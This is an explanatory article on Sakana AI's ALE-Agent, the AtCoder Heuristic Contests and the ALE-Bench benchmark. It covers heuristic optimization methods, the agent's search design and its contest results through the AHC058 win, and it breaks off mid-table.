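# Sakana AI's ALE-Agent in the AtCoder Heuristic Contests

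## What a heuristic contest asks for and how ALE-Bench scores it

ALE-Agent is a program by the Tokyo company Sakana AI that uses large language models to write and improve code for hard optimization problems. In 2025 Sakana AI entered it in the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC), online programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, where it competed against people under the account name fishylene. It placed 154th and 21st in its first two reported contests, and in December 2025 it won AHC 058. Sakana AI and AtCoder also built ALE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 past AHC problems that they published in June 2025. ALE stands for "algorithm engineering", the skill these contests test.

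### The contest

Each AHC consists of one new problem. Contestants write a program, which AtCoder runs on a set of inputs with a limit of a few seconds for each. Each output receives a score, which contestants try to maximize or, in some contests, minimize. A short contest lasts about four hours and a long one takes one to two weeks. Contestants can submit improved versions throughout the contest. After each submission they see their score on a hidden set of 50 to 300 inputs, and a live leaderboard shows how everyone else is doing. That leaderboard is the final result in a short contest, but after a long one AtCoder runs the programs again on a larger set of new inputs.

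Contestants also receive a tool that generates inputs and another that draws what their program did, so they can test on their own machines as much as they like. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) reports 10 to 18 contests a year, with around 1,000 participants each. The problems cover routing, planning, puzzles, statistical inference and the control of several robots at once.

In most other programming contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics or those on the site Codeforces, a problem has an intended solution. The judge marks each submission correct or incorrect, and a contestant is finished with the problem once their program passes every test. An AHC problem has no such end point, because finding the best possible answer would take too much computation. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method finds the best answer to every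 large case in a feasible time. Even the organizers don't know the highest possible score, and people often beat the winning score after the contest has closed.

### A worked example: AHC006

In AHC006, a four-hour contest from November 2021, contestants wrote a program to plan a food courier's route. The map is a square, 800 units on a side, with the office in the middle. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a customer at random positions at least 100 units apart. The courier must choose exactly 50 orders, start and end at the office, and visit each chosen restaurant before its customer. He can carry any number of dishes, so he can visit several restaurants before delivering anything. Distance is horizontal plus vertical, as on a street grid. The program reads the orders and has two seconds to print the chosen orders and the route.

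If the route has length T, the program earns round(10^8/(1000 + T)) points for that input. A route of 5,000 earns 16,667 points. Shortening it to 4,500 raises that to 18,182, a gain of 1,515 points or about 9%. The submission's score is the sum over 100 inputs, so the same improvement on all of them adds about 151,500 points. Each unit saved adds more points as the route gets shorter, so cutting another 500 units, to 4,000, gains 1,818 points and brings the total for that input to 20,000. A courier who took 50 orders at random and served them one after another would travel roughly 54,000 units and earn around 1,800 points. One invalid or late answer makes the whole submission score zero.

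There are too many possible solutions to check them all. Sakana AI estimates the number at roughly 10^200 in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, but a direct count gives about 10^228. There are about 10^85 ways to pick 50 orders from 1,000, and about 10^143 ways to arrange the 100 stops for each selection so that every restaurant comes before its customer.

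### Greedy method, beam search and simulated annealing

The quickest way to get a valid answer is a greedy method, which builds the route stop by stop and takes whatever looks best at each step. The obvious rule, driving to whichever is nearest, a new restaurant or a customer whose food is already on board, works badly. With 1,000 restaurants on the map, the nearest stop is nearly always another restaurant, so the courier fills up on nearby pickups and then has to make deliveries all over the city. A better greedy rule chooses the orders first and prefers those whose restaurant and customer are both close to the office. A square centred on the office and half as wide as the map contains both the restaurant and the customer for nearly 60 orders on average, which is enough to fill the quota without leaving the square. A contestant can write this in a few minutes, and it gives a respectable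 first submission.

Beam search reduces the risk from early mistakes by keeping several promising partial routes at each step instead of one. If the program keeps 100, it extends each of them by every plausible next stop, scores the resulting routes and keeps the best 100. A route that makes an early detour to a customer can then survive long enough for the detour to prove useful. Keeping only one route would make this the greedy method. A half-built route is hard to score. Its length so far favours a courier who has picked up many orders and delivered none, so the program has to add an estimate of how much the outstanding deliveries will add to the length. Keeping more routes also takes more time, and the program has only two seconds to run.

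Simulated annealing starts from a complete route, perhaps the greedy one, and improves it by random changes. One change might move a single stop to another place in the route. Another might drop one of the 50 orders and take on a new one. The set of changes that the program may make in one move is its neighbourhood, and designing it well is a large part of the craft. After each trial change the program computes the new length. If the route got shorter, it keeps the change. If the route got longer by d units, it still keeps the change with probability

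exp(−d / temperature),

where the temperature is a number that the program lowers as its two seconds run out. At temperature 20 the program accepts a loss of 10 units about 61% of the time. At temperature 2 it accepts the same loss about 0.7% of the time. Larger losses are rarer at any temperature: a loss of 50 gets through about 8% of the time at temperature 20 and practically never at 2.

A program that accepts only improvements soon reaches a route that no single change can shorten, although a much better one may be two or three changes away. The high temperature at the start lets the search leave such a route by accepting longer ones, and the low temperature at the end makes it settle. If the temperature stays too high, the route never settles, and if it falls too fast, the search gets stuck early.

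Speed matters just as much, because a faster program can try more changes, each of which may improve the solution. Moving one stop on a route changes only about six distances, so a good program recomputes only those. Because of gains like this, two contestants with the same idea can finish hundreds of places apart. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises their code at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest. According to Imajuku and colleagues, a fairly standard use of annealing or beam search is sometimes enough to do well in short contests, while long ones tend to reward more thorough trial and revision.

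### How ALE-Bench reproduces a contest

The benchmark's 40 problems come from the 49 rated contests that AtCoder had held by May 2025, with 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. An AHC administrator who co-wrote the paper selected ten relatively hard and varied problems, five short and five long, for a lite version. The full version is for comparing AI with people, and the lite version is for comparing AI agents with one another using fewer resources.

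An AI system works on each problem in a timed session, which can last up to the length of the original contest. During the session it can read the problem statement, run its code on public test cases (50 in the full version, 5 in the lite), generate more inputs, and draw the results with the contest's visualizer. Test runs return the score, the running time and any error messages. The system can submit only one program per problem, and submitting it ends the session. The program is then scored on private inputs that the system has not seen, which in the full version are the same inputs that decided the original contest.

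The rules try to keep the comparison fair:

- No human may help after the system has received the problem, except to restart it after a technical failure such as a network outage.
- The system may search the web for general programming knowledge, but it may not open pages that contain words such as "AtCoder" or "AHC" or the name of the problem.
- It may use public code libraries, but it may not reuse another contestant's submission.
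- Scoring takes place on one model of Intel server processor or an equivalent, which anyone can rent from Amazon. On a faster chip an annealing program would get through more trial changes in its two seconds and score higher for no good reason.

A system may use unlimited computing power to write its program, which matters a good deal for an agent that can write hundreds of candidates.

ALE-Bench still differs from a live contest in some ways. It has no live leaderboard, because AtCoder treats that data as confidential. Human contestants can watch other people's scores rise and sometimes guess from a sudden jump that a better approach exists, so the AI has the harder task in this respect. The AI also gets only one submission, whereas contestants in AHC006 could submit repeatedly and count their best result. The age of the problems helps the AI, because the oldest dates from March 2021 and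 algorithms or software that didn't exist then may now be available. The problems may also have been in a model's training data. AtCoder's hardware was slightly slower before the summer of 2023, but when Imajuku and colleagues ran some old solutions on the newer system, scores and rankings barely changed.

### Performance, average performance and rating

Raw scores cannot be compared across contests, because a total of 1.8 million might be excellent in one and poor in another. ALE-Bench therefore finds the rank that a program's score would have earned on the original leaderboard and converts that rank into a performance, a number usually between 0 and 3500. The conversion follows AtCoder's own system, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess and accounts for who took part. AtCoder assigns colours to ranges on this scale, including cyan for 1200 to 1599, yellow for 2000 to 2399, and red for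 2800 and above.

Many performances can be summarized by their mean, called average performance, or by a rating. Rating is the figure AtCoder publishes for its human contestants, and it rewards high results more than it penalizes low ones. This suits human contestants because AtCoder wants them to submit even when they expect a poor rank, and to try risky ideas that might work. An AI system that takes a fixed set of problems doesn't need this encouragement, and one or two very high results can lift its rating well above its usual standard. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend average performance for AI.

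ALE-Bench's own data show that a rating can hide uneven results and give a misleading picture of a model's typical performance. When models wrote one program per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same average performance, 841 and 832, but their ratings were 1194 and 1373. Gemini had reached a performance of 1600 on 5% of the problems and o4-mini-high on none. In another experiment, o4-mini-high could revise its programs for four hours. Its rating rose to 2104, which would put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance of 1520 corresponds only to the top 22.3%. People with ratings close to 2104 reach a performance of 1600 in 56.2% of their contests, while o4-mini-high did so on 32.5% of the problems. However, 5.0% of its results were 2400 or better, compared with 4.0% for those people.

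### From the first results to late 2026

OpenAI's o3-high had the best one-shot result in June 2025, with an average performance of 1044 on the 40 problems, compared with a human average of 1260. No other model passed 1000. In the one-shot setting, a model got up to five attempts if its code failed to run properly, but it could not improve the code once it worked. OpenAI's model reached 1600 on only two of the 40 problems and 2000 on none, whereas human contestants reach 2000 in 8.5% of their results.

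By November 2026, language models had beaten the human winner on at least one ALE-Bench problem, from AHC039, a short contest about drawing a polygon under a set of constraints. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave this problem to a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which improved its program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. When told to prefer bold changes over small, safe ones, the agent scored higher than both the first-place human and Claude Opus 5's own entry on the ALE-Bench leaderboard. The best language-model results on that problem were slightly higher still.

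That leaderboard, Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), tests models without an elaborate agent around them. In the 21 March 2026 version, the basic setting samples 15 responses from a model and counts the one with the median score on 50 local cases, so a single lucky program does not raise the result. Further settings let the model refine its work, up to a level that Imajuku and colleagues label x16. The research organization Epoch AI republishes the results and also uses average performance as its default measure.

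Agents have scored higher on the lite version, where ALE-Agent averaged 1879 in 2025. In January 2026, *KAPSO* reported a score of 1909 for the agent Leeroo. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) described an agent that rewrites its own search procedure as it works. It did better on all ten problems than the other search frameworks in the comparison, and its mean performance was 20.5% above that of EvoX, which adapts only certain parts of its search. On AHC026, a short contest, its final program would have placed first. Results on the lite version are not directly comparable with o3-high's 1044, because they cover ten problems instead of 40 and come from agents that test and revise many programs before submitting one.

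Producing a valid program no longer distinguishes one model from another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* dataset covers 102 models at five levels of refinement and records only whether the judge accepted each program. On that measure, o3-high scores 94.5% and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 96%.

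## How ALE-Agent writes and improves a program

ALE-Agent spends most of a contest improving programs that are already valid. Its scaffolding is the software that prompts the language model, runs the model's code and selects what to try next. The scaffolding suggests standard contest techniques in the prompts and develops many versions of a program in parallel. Imajuku and colleagues call these Method 1 and Method 2 in their description of the mid-2025 version, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

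### The search

The agent starts with only the problem statement and no human example. It sends the model many requests at once, each asking for an approach and a complete program, and gets back a varied batch of first drafts.

It then runs each draft on the same 50 test inputs. Each program gets a priority based on the share of inputs for which it produced a valid answer in time and on its score for those inputs.

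From there the agent runs a best-first search over programs. It takes the program with the highest priority and prompts the model for 30 improved versions, its "children". The children join the pool of candidates, and the parent leaves it for good, so the agent can't keep generating new versions directly from one early success. The agent then picks again from the whole pool, so if all 30 children are worse than an older program, the search goes back to the older one.

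Requesting the 30 children at once also saves time, because a reasoning model can take several minutes to answer but can handle many requests in parallel. The agent's machine tests the programs that have arrived, at about 10 seconds each, while it waits for the rest.

### What the model receives

To write a child program, the model receives the parent's code and results, including the score on every test input. It also receives the same information about the best program found so far, so that it can use ideas from a strong branch to improve a weak one. The design can also include a short summary of recent attempts, but Imajuku and colleagues left this out of the full agent. They thought a shared history might push the parallel branches towards the same ideas.

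The agent also adds one of four guidance prompts, chosen at random:

- **Speed.** The model looks for the slowest parts of the program and considers better algorithms and data structures, from small optimizations to a completely different approach.
- **Annealing state.** If the program uses simulated annealing, the model considers other ways to represent a solution. In the courier problem, a program could store the full sequence of 100 stops, or only the 50 chosen orders and let a quick greedy rule work out the route. Storing only the orders leaves far fewer possibilities to search, but each takes longer to score.
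- **Annealing neighbourhood.** The model considers which changes the program should try. The prompt mentions the balance between small and large moves, whether the moves can reach every valid solution, and how to keep solutions valid along the way.
- **Beam search.** The model considers adding a beam search or improving an existing one, including how many partial solutions to keep and how to score them.

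All four tell the model to think broadly and not to write code yet. After settling on a strategy, the model gets three conversation turns to implement it, with a test after each. The best of the three programs becomes the child, so a promising idea can still be used if the first attempt crashes or runs too slowly.

If the agent picks the prompts with equal probability, each one goes to about seven or eight of the 30 children. If the parent is a courier program that anneals by moving one stop at a time, some children might recompute distances faster, others might add a move that swaps one order for another, and a few might replace annealing with beam search. The prompts don't mention any particular problem. They give the sort of advice an experienced contestant would give a beginner, and the model has to work out how to apply it.

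### How large the search is

Imajuku and colleagues don't report how many times the agent expanded a program, but their cost figures suggest about ten expansions per problem. The full agent cost $100.33 per problem, at an average of $0.113 per model call, so it made about 890 calls. Expanding a program into 30 children with three turns each takes up to 90 of them. If the initial thinking takes a separate call, the estimate drops to seven or eight expansions. Failed calls raise it, because they left some parents with fewer than 30 children.

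The testing time suggests a similar size. Testing 90 programs at 10 seconds each takes 15 minutes, so at most 16 expansions fit in four hours. Imajuku and colleagues put the number of programs at roughly 1,000 per run.

This makes the search wide but shallow. With ten expansions, a program can have at most ten generations behind it, or 30 successive versions counting every turn. The same model working on one program at a time made about 70 to 80 calls in four hours, so it could revise a single program more times than the full agent could. At that pace, 890 calls in sequence would have taken about 50 hours.

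### What each part contributed

Imajuku and colleagues tested the two methods by running three configurations of ALE-Agent on the ten problems of the lite version, with up to four hours per problem. The base configuration develops a single program without guidance prompts and accepts a revision as soon as it passes the local tests. The second configuration adds the guidance prompts and the three turns of Method 1, and the third also adds Method 2's tree search with 30 children.

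They compared these with two simpler set-ups on the same model. In the first, sequential refinement, the model revises its program for four hours using test results and its own running summary. The second, OpenHands, is a general-purpose coding agent that can edit files, run commands and use a web browser. The call counts below are estimates based on the cost figures.

| Set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average performance | Position among people | Cost per problem | Calls per problem |
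|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 903 | top 82.8% | $3.25 | 24 |
| Sequential refinement | 1198 | top 54.1% | $11.10 | 71 |
| ALE-Agent, base | 1167 | top 56.9% | $7.64 | 67 |
| ALE-Agent with Method 1 | 1264 | top 46.7% | $11.12 | 82 |
| ALE-Agent with both methods | 1879 | top 6.8% | $100.33 | 890 |

OpenHands did worst partly because it often stopped long before its four hours were up. Its instructions may have contributed, since each round of feedback included the option to finish if it thought it had done its best, even though its initial instructions were to keep improving after a program passed. Its score of 903 is therefore weak evidence of what a general-purpose agent could do with the full time.

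The base configuration did about as well as sequential refinement, which is unsurprising because they work in much the same way. Method 1 added 97 points on average, but performance rose on six problems and fell on four. On AHC026 it went from 712 to 1320, and on AHC027 it dropped from 1168 to 719. Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of 97 points could easily be chance. Changing the model made a bigger difference. OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged 1411 with plain sequential refinement, for $7.22 per problem.

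The gain from Method 2 is much harder to attribute to chance. The full agent beat the version with only Method 1 on all ten problems, by 121 to 1,416 points. If the two versions were equally good, the full agent would win on all ten about once in a thousand times.

The reason Method 2 helped is less clear, because spending rose ninefold in the same step. The gain could have come from a better search method or from making more attempts. A fairer test would have given the single-program version the same $100, perhaps by keeping the best of nine independent runs, but Imajuku and colleagues did not run one. This step also removed the summary of past attempts, and that change may have helped or hurt.

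*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) gives some evidence that the choice of parent matters. It describes another Sakana AI system for improving code with language models. On a circle-packing problem, the system did worst when it started every new attempt from the initial program. Always revising the current best program worked well at first but soon stalled. Choosing parents at random, with better odds for good programs that had few children, kept producing improvements. ALE-Agent uses a different rule and works on different problems, so these results support its search only indirectly.

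Method 1 has a similar problem, because it combines the guidance prompts with the three turns, and either could account for whatever it added. The closest thing to a test without Method 1 is the live contest AHC046, where an early version of the agent used only the tree search and reached a performance of 1915. The full agent later reached 2153 on the same problem in the benchmark. But the early version also grew two trees at once, with 50 children per parent instead of 30, so the prompts and extra turns were not the only differences.

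### AHC039, the agent's best benchmark result

ALE-Agent did best on AHC039, a four-hour contest that AtCoder held in November 2024. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives the contest's title as "Purse Seine Fishing". The program receives a map of mackerel and sardines and must draw a closed net, with only horizontal and vertical edges, that catches as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible.

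On this problem, the base configuration reached a performance of 1661, Method 1 raised it to 2039, and the full agent reached 2880, equal to 5th place in the original contest. Imajuku and colleagues submitted the final program to AtCoder after the contest, and its official score also matched 5th place.

The program uses simulated annealing and a kd-tree, a data structure that divides the map into nested regions. When the program moves one edge of the net, only the fish in the strip the edge passes over change sides. The kd-tree can find them without checking every fish on the map.

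Lange and colleagues gave the program to ShinkaEvolve, which revised it over 50 generations and raised its performance to 3140, equivalent to 2nd place. One change stored the number of fish in each region of the kd-tree, so the program didn't have to recount them. Another added a kind of move that picks a fish on the wrong side of the net, such as a mackerel outside it, and shifts the nearest edge to correct the mistake. ALE-Agent had not found these changes in its own search, although its speed and neighbourhood prompts cover both kinds of improvement. Across all ten problems, ShinkaEvolve improved ALE-Agent's programs by about 2.3% on average, mostly without changing the basic algorithm.

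ALE-Agent's success on AHC039 fits its broader strength in simulated annealing. Two of the four guidance prompts deal with annealing, but they can't fully explain this strength. When o4-mini-high revised its own programs without those prompts, it reached 2000 or more on six of the 40 problems, and all six suited annealing.

Training data could also have helped ALE-Agent in AHC039, because the contest took place before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) had tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same contest because that model came out before the contest. Imajuku and colleagues saw no notable change in performance around the models' cutoff dates. An AHC organizer also checked 12 strong programs for signs of copying and found none, but those programs came from the sequential-refinement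 runs and did not include ALE-Agent's program for AHC039.

### Where the agent wastes effort

Sakana AI reports three recurring failures. The agent sometimes could not fix a bug. It repeatedly wrote programs that exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how much computation they would need. It also kept refining parts of a program that had little effect on the score.

The search limits the damage from bugs and slow code by giving a low priority to programs that crash or run too long on many inputs, and the agent can continue from another branch. A program that barely meets the time limit is more dangerous. In the sequential-refinement runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that took 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed. These passed the local tests, but small variations in running time pushed them over the limit on a few of the final inputs, and the whole submission scored zero. A human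 contestant would normally leave a wider margin.

This design is less able to stop the agent from polishing the wrong part of the code. The model is told how a program scored on each input and whether it finished in time, but a score doesn't show which part of the program needs work. Human contestants often find this out by watching the visualizer or timing each part of the code. The ALE-Agent experiments used only text feedback. Sakana AI has said that more detailed analysis of test runs could improve the agent.

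### The version of December 2025

When ALE-Agent won AHC058 in December 2025, it used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and made more than 4,700 calls to them during the four-hour contest. It still wrote many programs in parallel and built on the best ones. According to Sakana AI, this version also summarized the results of its attempts as written "insights" and used them when writing later programs.

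The insights covered the problem as well as the code. In AHC058, contestants planned the production of machines that make apples and of machines that make other machines. In its notes, the agent compared early purchases to investments that earn compound interest, and observed that different opening strategies led to very different results. Such observations can be useful to any later program, even one that shares no code with the earlier one.

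*Why Sakana AI's big win is a big deal for the future* (Dickson, 2026) reports that, according to what Sakana AI told VentureBeat, the insights keep the agent from retrying strategies that have already failed. The full agent of mid-2025 never expanded the same program twice, but without a history of past attempts, the model could propose the same bad idea in one branch after another. The insights restore some of the memory that Imajuku and colleagues had left out because they feared it would make the branches too similar.

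ShinkaEvolve similarly summarizes what has worked periodically and adds recommendations to later prompts. Lange and colleagues also tested whether using several models helped. On the circle-packing problem, a mixture of models did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, and the system did better still when it learned during the run which models to call more often.

No comparable experiment has tested the changes in ALE-Agent separately. The December version used the insights, stronger models and a much larger budget, and any of these could have improved its results. Sakana AI's early analysis suggests that the insights, the number of calls and the built-in contest knowledge were all important, but the company left the question of which elements contributed most to future research.

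## What happened in the live contests

### AHC046: an unfinished agent

ALE-Agent's first live contest was AHC046, a short contest in the spring of 2025, when Sakana AI was still building the agent. This early version had two search trees but no guidance prompts. It checked its best program every five minutes and submitted it if the score had improved. Imajuku and colleagues report that it finished 154th with a performance of 1915, which put it in the top 16%.

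That was a strong result, given that the live entry used ALE-Agent's tree search without its guidance prompts. When Imajuku and colleagues later ran ALE-Agent on the same problem in the benchmark, the versions that worked on a single program scored only 725 without the prompts and 737 with them. The live entry scored more than twice as much. On this problem, at least, most of the improvement seems to have come from the tree search and the extra attempts that came with it.

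### AHC047: 82nd to 21st

On 18 May 2025 the agent entered AHC047 and came 21st among more than 1,000 contestants. Sakana AI attributes this result to two improvements the agent made to its simulated annealing program.

One was a faster way to calculate the score. The agent's program used an approximation based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs. If an event happens m times on average, the chance that it happens at least once is about

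1 − e^(−m).

Suppose a computer generates a random text a million letters long, and a certain word has a one in two million chance of starting at any position. The word appears 0.5 times on average, so the chance that the text contains it is about 39%. If it appeared three times on average, the chance would be about 95%. The program only has to compute the average, which is usually much easier than computing the exact probability. The formula is less accurate when occurrences come in clusters. A word like "aaa" can overlap with itself, so one occurrence makes another more likely immediately after it. Sakana AI considers the approximation essential to a high score in this contest.

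The other improvement was a more varied set of annealing moves. The code for these moves grew from about 40 lines in an early version of the program to 280 in the final one. A caption in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's ALE AI agent cracks the top 21* gives the two versions' scores as 4.9 million and 6.2 million, a gain of about 27%. Sakana AI says that the new moves lifted the agent from 82nd place to 21st, but it did not test them separately from any other changes to the program.

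Sakana AI kept entering the agent in contests after that. It often ranked highly but did not win until AHC058. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, says that in this period the agent mostly chose solutions that the problem authors had expected. It gained places by implementing and tuning them better than the many people who had the same ideas, especially in short contests.

### The problem in AHC058

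AHC058 was a four-hour contest held on 14 December 2025. It had 804 participants, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*. Hiroomi Nochide, then 24th in the AHC world rankings, wrote the problem. He works for ALGO ARTIS, the company that hosted the contest.

The machines in the contest come in ten types, each with four levels. A level 0 machine makes apples, a level 1 machine makes level 0 machines of its own type, and so on up to level 3. In each of the 500 turns, the program can spend apples to upgrade one machine, and the prices vary enormously. The aim is to finish with as many apples as possible. Nochide (itigo on AtCoder) explains in the official commentary, *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), that he got the idea from idle games such as *Antimatter Dimensions*, where players keep reinvesting what they earn.

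A simplified version with two levels shows why timing matters so much. An apple machine makes one apple per turn. A machine-maker makes one apple machine per turn, and each new machine starts work on the following turn. Suppose that one machine-maker costs as much as ten apple machines:

| Turns left | Apples from ten apple machines | Apples from one machine-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4,950 |
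| 50 | 500 | 1,225 |
| 21 | 210 | 210 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 |

Buying the machine-maker with 50 turns left instead of 100 cuts its output by three-quarters, and in the last 20 turns it is the worse purchase. Output grows roughly with the square of the remaining time when there is one level of machine-makers, and with the fourth power when there are three.

In the contest, a program starts with too few apples to buy the best machine, so it has to build up an income with cheaper machines and decide when to move on to more expensive ones. It can spend apples gained early on further upgrades, so two plans that differ only in their first few purchases can produce very different results.

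### What Nochide expected contestants to do

The most important decision is which type of machine to invest in, and small annealing moves are bad at changing it. Suppose a plan puts most of its upgrades into type 4, and type 8 would be better but costs more. Switching a single upgrade to type 8 makes the plan worse, because one upgrade of an expensive type achieves little without the others. The plan improves only after many upgrades have switched, so the annealing program would first have to accept a long series of worse plans.

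Nochide therefore expected a solution to compare many overall plans with a quick method, then refine the details of the promising ones with annealing. His own greedy method picks one type and level as a checkpoint. Until it can buy that machine, it chooses whichever upgrades will get it there soonest. After that, it spends everything on the same type. There are only 40 possible checkpoints, so the program can try them all. A longer version adds an intermediate target.

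He also wrote a beam search that keeps 5,000 partial plans at each step. It merges plans that have made the same upgrades in a different order, so that duplicates don't take up space. His commentary lists the score of each sample solution and the place it would have earned:

| Nochide's sample solution | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy method | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Annealing with small moves | 828,003,211 | 46th |
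| Greedy method with checkpoints | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Checkpoints, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |

The greedy method with checkpoints beats annealing with small moves even though it does no fine-tuning. According to Nochide, annealing is good at deciding when to upgrade but poor at choosing the type. Beam search chooses the type well but is weak at investing for the distant future, so the two methods work best together.

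### The agent's solution

ALE-Agent's winning program also began with a greedy method and refined the result by annealing. It differed from Nochide's solutions in how it built the first plan and in how freely the annealing could change it.

Its greedy method had adjustable parameters and some randomness, so the program could generate many different plans for the same input and start from a good one. The method also used a rule that Sakana AI calls "virtual power", which gives some value to machines that are not working yet. Without such a rule, a greedy method can undervalue the higher levels, because upgrading a machine that makes other machines brings in no apples while those machines are idle.

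The annealing stage had the usual small moves, such as changing one step of the plan or swapping two. It also had three kinds of large move, which rebuilt a big part of the plan with the greedy method. In the example above, a large move could replace a long series of type 4 upgrades with type 8 upgrades at once, so the program could compare two complete plans without passing through the bad plans in between. Sakana AI found that these moves contributed a great deal to the final score.

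Large moves take longer to compute, so speed was important here too. The agent wrote a fast simulation of the machines, stored values the program would reuse and removed unnecessary calculations. Sakana AI says a person would not have had time to optimize the code in such detail by hand.

The agent beat Nochide's best sample solution by about 0.24%, using a good combination of known ideas that the problem's author had not thought of. Sakana AI calls the algorithm novel, which is a strong word for it. Large neighbourhoods are an established technique in optimization, and the runner-up, yosupo, one of the best human contestants, took a similar approach using them. Iwata attributes the agent's advantage over yosupo to its varied greedy method for rebuilding the plan.

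### How the agent won

The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours. Its first submission took first place on the live leaderboard. It then competed closely with yosupo, who overtook it for a while. The agent regained first place about two and a half hours into the contest and stayed there until the end.

ALE-Agent won by about 0.08%. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 848,373,282 points for the agent and 847,674,723 for the best human, a difference of 698,559. The next person was another 735,852 points behind, so the agent's lead was about as large as the gap between second and third place. These scores fit Nochide's commentary, in which his best sample solution would have finished fifth overall, just behind the third-best human.

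During the four hours, the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute in total, with both models set to a high level of reasoning. Sakana AI puts the total cost at about $1,300, with about $1,000 for the models and the rest for servers and other infrastructure. The model fees were roughly ten times the mid-2025 agent's cost per problem on the benchmark.

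Results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b suggest that an agent has to learn from its attempts, not just make a large number of them. Wizwand also lists a score of 772,429,752 for the best of 25,600 programs from this model, well below the score of Nochide's simple annealing program, which came 46th. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduces TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train the model while it works on a problem. With this method, gpt-oss-120b reached 848,414,228 in January 2026, slightly more than ALE-Agent's winning score. The comparison is a loose one because ALE-Agent did not use gpt-oss-120b.

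### What Nochide and Iwata made of it

Sakana AI published comments from both men with its account of the win. Neither was a complete outsider, since Nochide wrote the problem and Iwata co-wrote the ALE-Bench paper.

Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models. He thought a high score would need a good greedy method, and that designing one would take insight from experiments, which language models usually lack. He was stunned when fishylene won. After reading the agent's logs, he praised its "clever" annealing method and wondered how the agent had found it. He had not anticipated that method when he wrote the problem.

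But he found no sign in the logs of the insight he had been looking for, and he judged that people had still done better on the greedy part. He concluded that humans remain more accurate thinkers and that the agent's advantage came from combining a language model's reasoning with an enormous amount of trial and error. His sample solutions make this plausible. A contestant who understood the value of concentrating on one type could write a greedy method good enough for 31st place without any annealing. ALE-Agent could manage with a less insightful greedy method because its annealing program repeatedly used that method to rebuild the plan and kept the versions that worked.

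Iwata was more impressed by how the agent had improved since the earlier contests. He said that this time it had found a solution that exceeded the author's expectations.

### AtCoder's rules on AI

Sakana AI had AtCoder's permission to enter the agent in all of these contests. Imajuku and colleagues point out in the ALE-Bench paper that secretly entering an AI system breaks the rules. Apart from having this permission, the agent competed in AHC046 and AHC047 under the same rules as everyone else.

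After the first two contests, AtCoder worked with Sakana AI on new rules for the use of AI. Sakana AI wanted the contests to remain a place where people could enjoy competing with one another and improve their skills. The rules prohibit some uses of generative AI but not all. The version of 16 June 2025 applied both in AHC057, the contest before the agent's win, and in AHC059, the first contest after it. When people registered for AHC059, AtCoder also asked them to fill in a survey about the AI rules.

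AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* announced an exhibition match between the championship's human finalists and an OpenAI agent. A person who won the contest and beat the agent would receive a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen on top of the 1,000,000 yen first prize.

When choosing a problem, some authors now consider how well language models can do on it. In *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬*, tomerun (2026) describes picking a problem for AHC060, in early 2026, partly because a language model had struggled badly when left to solve it alone. tomerun also liked that contestants could score well with a well-designed greedy method, without annealing or beam search. Such a problem gives less of an advantage to an agent whose best results have come from annealing. Still, a model working alone is much weaker than an agent that makes thousands of calls, and Nochide had also expected his problem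 to be hard for AI.

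## How much the results show about long algorithm engineering

After ALE-Agent won AHC058, Sakana AI claimed that agents using several frontier models and plenty of computing power can now match or exceed top human experts at complex tasks that need extended reasoning. The 2025 results fit better with the company's concession, in the same announcement, that AI does not always do this yet and that tasks lasting several days are still a goal.

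### One win and a rating of 2592

Sakana AI calculates ALE-Agent's rating over all its contests, including its one win, as 2592. That would put it 66th among AtCoder's active users, or roughly in the top 1%, based on the 6,139 active users AtCoder had in the spring of 2025.

A contestant with this rating usually performs below 2592, because ratings give more weight to high results. In AtCoder data published by Imajuku and colleagues, people rated between 2500 and 2600 have an average performance of 2066 and reach 2400 in only 27% of their contests.

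The agent's rating is also harder to interpret than a person's. The unfinished program that came 154th in AHC046 and the one that won AHC058 used the same account but had different designs, so the rating of 2592 may be too low for the newest version. The rating is based on few results, since there were only 13 numbered contests from AHC046 to AHC058, whereas people rated 2500 to 2600 have entered 31 on average.

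The agent won by only 0.08%, so a different set of test inputs might have put yosupo first, although the agent would still have finished ahead of nearly everyone else. Sakana AI acknowledges that the agent's results are inconsistent and says it wants to make them more stable.

### Short contests and long ones

AHC046, AHC047 and AHC058 were short contests. The best evidence on longer problems comes from the lite version of ALE-Bench, where the mid-2025 agent worked on five short and five long problems. The last column gives the results for the version that used the guidance prompts but developed only one program at a time.

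| Contest | Time people had | Full ALE-Agent | One program at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC015 | 4 hours | 2446 | 1315 |
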